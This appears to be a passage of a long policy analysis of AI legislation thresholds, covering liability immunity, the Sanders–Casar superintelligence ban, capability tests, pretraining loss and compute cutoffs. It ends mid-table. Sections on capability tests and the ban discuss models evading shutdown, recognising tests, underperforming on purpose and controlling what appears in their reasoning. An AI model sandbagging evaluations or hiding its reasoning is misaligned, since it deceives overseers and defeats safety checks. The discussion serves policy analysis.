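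Cimino said Anthropic had added a power for courts to halt a developer's internal use of a model, which thezvi welcomed as a big improvement. After the criticism, Cimino said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the casualty and damage figures and that the bar for Commerce must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also promised clearer wording on the states' role in making sure laboratories can shut down their models.

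*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, went further. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the essay said the government could block both the release and the internal training or use of a model for "unacceptable risk", under a defined administrative process. That wording would let the government weigh the size of a harm together with its probability, and the process sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a court order. In passages quoted by thezvi, the essay also says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to do more in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

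These principles are not yet statutory language. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December, so it is unclear whether "unacceptable risk" would still mean more than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

### When a higher toll means less liability

A harm threshold can also protect a company from lawsuits when the harm exceeds it. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verification organisations immune from claims over losses when a catastrophic risk materialises in a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a catastrophic risk counts as materialising only when the harm passes the statutory figures, people could sue an organisation that carelessly approved a model after an incident with 40 casualties, but not after one with 60.

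Without this immunity, perhaps few firms would agree to assess frontier models, because one mistaken approval could bankrupt them. The immunity does not cover developers, though an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given them similar protection.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill's full text, defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in property. A frontier model has to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it without meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

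- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

The first condition does not include ordinary negligence, the basis of most claims after an industrial accident. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model with a broken safeguard, and someone uses it to make a chemical weapon. If the damage is below $1 billion, the victims can all sue when 99 people are injured, but none of them can when 100 are. The developer would therefore have reason to argue in court that at least 100 people were injured, while the victims would have reason to argue that the number was lower.

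The bill also used its coverage threshold to protect developers from liability, whereas such thresholds usually impose duties, as in SB 1047. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of compute. A small developer whose model cost $5 million would have remained liable for negligence, while its largest competitors would not.

Developers had to do little to qualify for immunity. The protocol had to describe tests, risk thresholds and safeguards only in summary, and nobody had to judge whether they were adequate. The developer had to follow the protocol only before release, so it might have kept its immunity even if it stopped its monitoring a month later. It needed no new documents for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the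 EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

Supporters of such a bill can argue that damages from a catastrophe would exceed any company's assets anyway, and that immunity gives developers a reason to publish their safety practices. American nuclear law limits liability on partly similar grounds. But the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines its limit with compulsory insurance and, since 1975, an industry fund, so victims of a reactor accident would receive money. SB 3444 provided no insurance or fund and would have left victims of the worst accidents to bear their own losses unless they could find someone else to sue.

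State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI supported the bill, which PPC Land described as a notable shift from resisting restrictive bills to backing a permissive one. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic opposed the bill. The bill did not pass in the spring session. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

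Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits and reporting. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce that law, but Legal Examiner points out that injured people can still sue under existing negligence and product liability rules, no matter how many people a model has hurt.

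## Coverage by capability: the proposed ban on superintelligence and measures other than compute

A small model can be dangerous, as Governor Newsom said when he vetoed SB 1047, and a distilled model can do nearly everything its larger original can while using far fewer than 10^26 operations. A law could avoid both problems by covering models based on what they can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would go further and make certain capabilities illegal, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

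### What the bill bans and what it pauses

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as any system that either outperforms people at mental work in most domains or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

In a radio interview before the bill's text came out, Casar defined superintelligence more narrowly than the bill does, as AI that is smarter than humans, impossible to control and able to defy commands to turn off (WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, 2026). The bill would ban a system that outperformed people at most tasks even if it obeyed every command.

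A court would also need to know which humans to compare the system with, because outperforming an ordinary adult at most written tasks is far easier than outperforming the best specialist in every field. To be covered by the bill, a system must exceed human performance in most domains. A summary by Sanders and Casar sets a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

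Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that defines superintelligence without comparing AI with human ability. The non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the definition covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or get round human authorities. An obedient system that was better than people at chemistry and law would probably be legal under it, but a much narrower system that could disable the army's communications might be illegal.

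The American bill also has a compute cutoff, though its permanent ban applies to a model of any size. The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. By CSIS's count, about eighteen models had passed that figure in May 2026. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department would have to approve each model before deployment.

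### The precursor traits

The ban would also cover systems well short of superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen's Reason article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six of them. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, including for internal use.

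Reason quotes the first trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, mentions several others: evading shutdown, launching unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

Schlangen's main criticism is that a ban based on these traits would outlaw AI already in use, judging by the sponsors' own statements. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are among the listed traits.

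Sanders and Casar do not appear to have answered this directly, but the release suggests that they intended it. Casar says there that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". The department would also supervise the removal of such capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing them.

The criticism is stronger where the bill covers more than its sponsors say. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told journalists the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which the article describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. But the first trait also covers a system that only speeds up research that people direct. Congress could fix this by deleting "or greatly accelerate" or by stating how much acceleration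 counts.

The vagueness matters more in the Sanders bill than in SB 53, where a large developer that misjudges a "material" risk faces a fine of at most $1 million. Company decision-makers who recklessly violated the Sanders bill's ban could go to prison. HK01 reports that the government could also dissolve the company, seize its assets, and bar employees who weren't decision-makers from the industry for ten years.

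The two versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Its drafters would have to define that term, because the present bill uses it once without defining it, according to Schlangen.

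### Would a current model be legal?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the Midas Project's complaint under SB 53, would probably be illegal under the proposed ban because of its hacking ability. OpenAI itself rated the model "critical" for cyberattacks. The company could argue that its safeguards stop customers from using that ability, but this would not help if the hacking trait, like the research trait, depends on what a model has the capacity to do. A prosecutor would need to prove only one of the ban's traits.

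The research trait would be much harder to prove. The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic, where the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If OpenAI's position is similar, a court might well consider a doubling "great", but probably not the 30% increase at the low end of the range.

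METR's estimate also describes a whole company, with many models, hundreds of researchers and a large supply of chips, whereas the bill bans individual systems. A prosecutor would have to show how much of the acceleration came from Astra.

The word "automate" is no easier to apply. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Astra may therefore be legal on this point if a model has to automate the whole research process. If automating any part of it is enough, the ban would also cover much weaker models that write code for experiments.

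### Capability levels that companies set themselves

California, New York and Illinois use capability more cautiously. They use compute and revenue to determine which companies have the heavier duties. Each of those companies then sets capability thresholds in its own framework, along with the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them.

For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model with which at least 30% of novices can complete the laboratory steps for growing a virus. The company would break the law if 35% succeeded in its tests and it released the model without the restrictions, but the promise wouldn't apply if 28% succeeded.

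This arrangement avoids the main practical problem with a capability trigger, because a company knows the law covers it before it has a model to test. The company can also choose tests that suit its models and replace them when they become too easy, without waiting for a legislature to act.

The disadvantage is that the company chooses the number. The statute would allow a rival to set its threshold at 60%. A company can also raise its threshold when a new model is about to reach it. SB 53 requires the company to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass it but does not prevent the change.

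The company also judges whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis. SB 53 does not assign any official to settle such a disagreement in advance. It also does not list faster AI research as a catastrophic harm, so a company could probably leave this threshold out of its legal framework.

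Illinois's audits will not check whether the thresholds are sensible, and the FRONTIER Act's outside assessments would check this only for very large developers. A simpler improvement would be for an agency to publish minimum thresholds for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and let companies set stricter ones.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as another measure that regulators and companies could use. He wanted developers to compare their models by it and to base shared safety standards on it. OpenAI published its own figures to start the process.

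Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to follow instructions, reason at length or work as an agent. To measure the loss, a developer gives the model text that it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. With *N* tokens, and *p* as that probability,

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all the tokens.

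A lower loss means better prediction. A model with a loss of 0.90 gives the correct token a probability of about 41% on average (geometric mean), and one with a loss of 0.70 gives it about 50%. Pachocki also calls this measure log-perplexity. Pachocki, as quoted by thezvi, says that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, and that he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

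Loss has two advantages over compute as a legal trigger. It measures the result of training, so a limit of 0.76 would still apply to a developer that reached it with a tenth of the usual compute. Developers can also track loss during training, so a limit could apply before the model was finished.

Comparing losses between different companies' models is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 4,500-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900 nats. If one company's method divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90 nats per token. If the other's divides it into 900 longer tokens, its model's loss is 1.00. Dividing the total loss by bytes gives both models the same figure, 0.20 nats (about 0.29 bits) per byte.

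Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's, because the models divide text in the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test passages. MAI-2 Base's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. A law would need an official set of test passages, kept secret so that nobody could train on them.

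### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, in a post that also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His main objection was that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

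| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best, meaning it had the lowest loss, but it scored 12 points below o3 on capability. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Moving the limit would not have helped, because GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

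These figures are strong evidence against using loss as the only trigger. OpenAI's graph also supports Kaplan. As thezvi points out, it shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was much more capable. But the examples mostly come from a period when reasoning models were new and developers were making their largest gains after pretraining. The loss of OpenAI's models has been falling again since GPT-5.3. Pachocki could fairly answer that a limit on loss would slow progress from pretraining, one of the two main sources, even if regulators needed another measure for gains made after it.

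Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would be easy to manipulate and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise a score instead of doing what its users want. He noted that Anthropic's larger recent models had done better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weaker because it covers only four models and because, as Kaplan cautioned, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which may partly explain the better scores.

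He preferred a combination of measures, including capability indices, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and external auditors working inside the companies. He also suggested that developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Because it rates the finished model, it includes capability gained through reinforcement learning.

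An index can cover important models that a size test misses. A cutoff of 140 on Anthropic's version would have included o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not GPT-4.5. The three included models fell below both of SB 1047's size tests.

A legislature would have to choose between a fixed score and one that moves with the best models. A fixed score gradually covers more developers, as SB 1047's abandoned performance clause would have done. A moving score needs a generous margin below the leader, because the lead changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. If a law covered only the leader, a different company might have to comply every two months. If it covered every model within ten points of the leader, the set of covered companies would change less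 often.

Neither kind of score measures danger directly, so a score of 140 doesn't show that a model can help make a pathogen. The law would also have to specify who calculates the index and which tests it includes. Otherwise, a private group could change which companies the law covers by replacing one test. An index therefore works better as one factor among several, as benchmark results are under Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, or as an alternative criterion for coverage in a law that also has a compute cutoff.

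### Difficulties with any capability test

A developer can't measure a model's abilities until it has trained the model. Under the Sanders bill, a company that started training in January and discovered in June that its model could design pathogens would already have developed and possessed an illegal system. It could argue that it had not been reckless, but a company that didn't want to rely on that defence might avoid testing. Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring tests at set points during training and by penalising failure to test instead of bad results. They can also let compute trigger early duties, such as security, and test results trigger later ones.

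Tests also become too easy. METR measures models by how long a human would need to do the tasks they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The range was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If a law had applied to models above 24 hours, nobody could have told whether it covered this one. Lee notes that METR could add harder tasks. A regulator could do the same, but only if the statute let it change the test without a new vote.

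The result of a capability test depends on how hard the tester tries. A model with a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9^20). Giving the model better tools or more computing time, or testing a version without safeguards, can also change the result. A rule should therefore set a minimum testing effort, based on what a well-funded attacker would do, along with the pass mark.

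Developers near a capability threshold have a reason to understate what their models can do. They could choose weak tests, or train a model to do badly on the tests that count and restore the ability later. Hidden test questions and outside testers make this harder, particularly if the testers can retrain a copy of the model, because an ability that appears after very little extra training was probably there before.

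A model might also underperform on purpose, without its developer's knowledge, if it recognises a test and has learned that a good result leads to restrictions. Its written reasoning may not reveal this. Kaplan reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its reasoning when asked to. Pretraining loss could be a useful check, because a model that predicts text unusually well but does badly on a dangerous task deserves a closer look. The mismatch alone would not prove that the model was underperforming on purpose. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored worse, probably because it lacked o3's training in reasoning.

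## Whether training compute still picks out the most capable models

Training compute avoids most of the difficulties of capability tests because it doesn't depend on how a model performs. But cutoffs of 10^25 or 10^26 operations work only if the models above them are the ones that most need attention. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed figures suggesting that some of the most capable models are below the American cutoff.

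### The argument in 2024

*Training Compute Thresholds: Opportunities and Limitations in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the standard case for compute cutoffs. Compute is measurable, known in advance and hard to cut without getting a worse model. Large amounts are expensive, so a high cutoff exempts anyone without a great deal of money. For years, larger training runs had also produced models that did better at a wider range of tasks, so compute correlated with capability.

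Like Newsom's advisory group a year later, they recommended using compute only as a first filter, with test results then helping to decide which safeguards a developer needs. They also wanted regulators to update the compute threshold and add other measures as the technology changed.

Training compute correlated loosely with capability. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares models' training compute with the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Ten times the compute went with tasks about five times as long. But newer models had better training methods as well as more compute, and according to the essay, its comparison cannot separate the two effects. Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with roughly as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks.

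Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized compute cutoffs in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, that small models kept outperforming much larger ones, and that nobody could predict well which abilities would appear at which scale. She preferred cutoffs that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

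Both sides therefore wanted cutoffs to be updated and supplemented with other measures. They differed mainly on how much it matters when a cutoff misclassifies a model. Covering a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork for its developer, but if the cutoff misses a dangerous model, someone has to find it another way. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the cutoff. California, New York and Illinois have no such step, so they rely on their 10^26 figure for more than Heim and Koessler thought a cutoff should do.

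### Forecasts of how many models each cutoff will cover

In 2025, forecasters worried mostly that fixed cutoffs would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the numbers up to the end of 2028 in three steps:

- **Total compute.** The growth of training compute from 2017 to 2023 suggested a 6.3-fold increase each year. A separate analysis of chip production and use suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which comes to (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1-fold a year.
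- **The share for training.** They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other work.
- **The split between large and small models.** They assumed that the pattern of 2017 to 2023 would continue. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations.

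They then drew random models from each size band until the band's compute ran out. In 2023 the top band had about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for six models averaging 2 × 10^25 each. As total compute grows while the cutoff stays fixed, each year adds more covered models than the year before.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. In its median scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and smaller models follow the historical spread of sizes. Investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches about $1 trillion by 2030 in the aggressive one.

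| Source and date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Count for April 2025, cited by Kumar and Manning | About 30 | 2 |
| CSIS count for May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Epoch AI forecast for the start of 2027 | | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI forecast for 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

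The forecasts do not directly show how many models a law would cover. Both rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which omits many smaller ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them counted as notable. The list also counts each new training run once. DeepSeek's R1 is V3 with further training, so the two count as one model, though a law may treat them as two. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules will not apply to models that companies offer only outside the EU, and may not apply to image and video generators.

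So far, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is well below the forecasts. Epoch AI's median forecast was about ten by the start of 2026, but CSIS found three in May 2026. Reaching 30 by January 2027 would take a tenfold rise in eight months. Kumar and Manning's lower bound of 45 by the end of 2028 is still possible, but the number would have to nearly triple every year.

The figures for 10^25 are harder to compare. A model's training compute does not change after release, so CSIS must have either counted a narrower group than the 30 models in Kumar and Manning's paper or used revised estimates.

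Slower growth in computing power may explain part of the shortfall. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with the 4.1-fold growth in AI workloads that Kumar and Manning assumed. Another possible reason is that developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic has since given a third reason, that a developer can improve its models without training many of them above 10^26.

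### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, in a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the disclosure and the law measure roughly the same thing.

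Kaplan did not say which models are above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov guessed on the forum LessWrong that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. He based the guess partly on what the company charges for using its models.

Kaplan's post does not work through the effect on particular laws, so the following is inferred from the disclosure and the statutes. Under SB 53, Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer and still needs a safety framework, since "most" implies that at least one model passed the cutoff. But the framework does not have to cover the models below 10^26, and the company does not have to publish transparency reports on them or tell the state if someone steals their parameters and injures people with them. By definition, these models cannot pose a "catastrophic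 risk" under the law's main provisions, even if they were the most capable in the world when released.

The same would be true in New York and Illinois. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could not use the emergency power to stop such a model unless it was a copy or descendant of one already under an order. The EU's cutoff of 10^25 probably covers more of these models, but it may not cover them all, because Anthropic added that many took considerably less than 10^26. The EU also counts compute that developers use to make private training data, so a model's European total could be higher than the one Anthropic had in mind.

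The public knows a good deal about these models because Anthropic publishes detailed reports on them anyway. The gap would matter more with a less open company. If a rival trained as efficiently and never went above 10^26, it would not be a frontier developer, and none of the three state laws would apply to it.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that a 10^26 cutoff alone may miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. California officials gave Pho a different explanation if they meant that the harm was too small, though either reason would be enough to leave the break-in unregulated. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so his explanation is hard to check for a break-in by OpenAI's models.

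### How quickly a fixed cutoff goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the test's difficulty, *α* a number for how sharply scores rise on that test, and *σ* an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

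At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after *t* years. The table compares this with two other estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* put the reduction at 60-fold a year.

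| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The American cutoff of 10^26 operations dates from Biden's order of October 2023 and has not changed since. If efficiency has risen sixfold a year since then, it is now about 250 times higher, and a model that would have needed 10^26 operations with 2023 methods would now need about 4 × 10^23.

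A critic of the sixtyfold estimate replied that it depended on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. The critic is probably right that sixtyfold exaggerates progress among the most efficient models, but regulators still have reason to consider the estimate. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass 10^26 operations, and if an inefficient company is the first to reach a dangerous ability, followers may need only a small fraction of its compute.

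A single rate also does not fit training runs of every size. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Dangerous abilities may therefore become available to small developers more slowly than the table suggests.

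At these rates, a cutoff in operations measures only about a third of recent progress. Efficiency rises sixfold a year and computing power 2.5-fold, so efficiency accounts for ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 2.5), or about 66%, of the combined growth. Chip sales are only a rough stand-in for the size of training runs, but *My picture of the present in AI* similarly puts efficiency's share at perhaps 60% or 80%. Kaplan agrees that algorithmic progress has dominated.

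### Capability that a training total misses

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. More compute meant training a larger model on more text, which reliably produced a better model. Developers now get much of their improvement in other ways.

**Reinforcement learning.** Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. In reinforcement learning, it then makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems, generating 10,000 tokens per attempt. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and another six to train on, for a total of 8 × 10^23 operations. That adds less than 7% to the compute, though it may make a model that was weak at programming strong at it. SB 53 and the EU both count these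 operations, with the same weight as any others.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as over the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that they caused it, but it fits Kaplan's data, where models with nearly the same pretraining loss differed widely in capability.

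**Computation at the time of use.** A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering, it uses a hundred times as much and may solve a problem that it would otherwise fail. A user can also run thousands of copies and keep the best result. None of this computation adds to the training total, and a million of those long answers would use only 2 × 10^22 operations. Legislators could hardly count it in advance, since it depends on what customers do later. It is limited because somebody has to pay for every run, and picking the best of many answers requires a way to check them. A wealthy company or government could still get results from a model below the training cutoff that ordinary users could not.

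**Distillation and other borrowing.** ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers benefit from following American ones. They train on American models' outputs, adopt proven methods, buy similar training tasks at lower prices, and read published research. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this borrowing. By that estimate, borrowing roughly halves the lag, and a follower's compute total doesn't include the borrowed work that other companies paid for.

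**Reuse of existing models.** Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep training older base models instead of starting afresh. Under a law like SB 53, a new model's compute total then depends on which earlier model it was built from. Suppose a company has a base model that took 8 × 10^25 operations and uses 10^25 more for each of five new versions. If each version builds on the last, the third reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and counts as a frontier model. If all five are built directly from the base, each totals 9 × 10^25 and none qualifies.

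### Lowering the cutoff

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a cutoff of 10^25 operations for large developers. According to McCandlish, it had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes the company trains more efficiently and so has more models whose training compute falls between the two figures. That makes the proposal more credible, although a company that already reports on its models gives up little by supporting it.

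Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, would cover fewer extra models than the size of the cut suggests. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, about twice as many models exceed 10^25 as exceed 10^26. CSIS's count for May 2026 gives a ratio of six to one, but that is only about eighteen models, many of them from companies that already have frontier duties.

A lowered compute threshold would soon need lowering again. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, abilities that now take 10^26 operations to train will take fewer than 10^25 by early 2028. If a state started drafting a law next spring, its new threshold could be out of date within months of taking effect.

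### Tying the cutoff to the largest training run

A law could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number, whereas a fixed cutoff covers more models every year.

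But the rule makes one company's duties depend on how much compute another uses. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the cutoff would be 5 × 10^25. If a rival then trained a model with 3 × 10^27, the cutoff would rise to 3 × 10^26, and models between the two cutoffs would no longer be covered, though they would be just as dangerous as before. Efficient developers would benefit most. Companies also keep their compute secret, so an agency would have to collect the figures and publish a cutoff each year.

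### Updating by regulation

Updating the compute threshold regularly is not straightforward, because growing training runs are a reason to raise it and better methods are a reason to lower it. The European Commission can do either, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows only increases.

Lowering the figure fast enough to keep up with efficiency would soon become impractical. At a sixfold reduction each year, 10^26 would fall to 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. Hundreds of models are already near or above that level, and most are ordinary. A law therefore has to state the purpose of its cutoff. An agency that aims to watch the leading developers can raise the figure as they grow. But no compute figure will for long catch every model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen without also covering many harmless models.

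### Joining tests with "or"

SB 1047 covered only developers that met both its compute and cost tests, and the FRONTIER Act likewise requires developers to meet both its revenue and spending tests. Each test added this way removes developers from coverage, while joining tests with "or" adds developers that one test alone would miss. The table applies four rules to invented models in a year when the largest training run took 5 × 10^26 operations.

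| Model | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, large developers only | At least a tenth of the largest run | Above 10^26 or a high capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's mediocre model, 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
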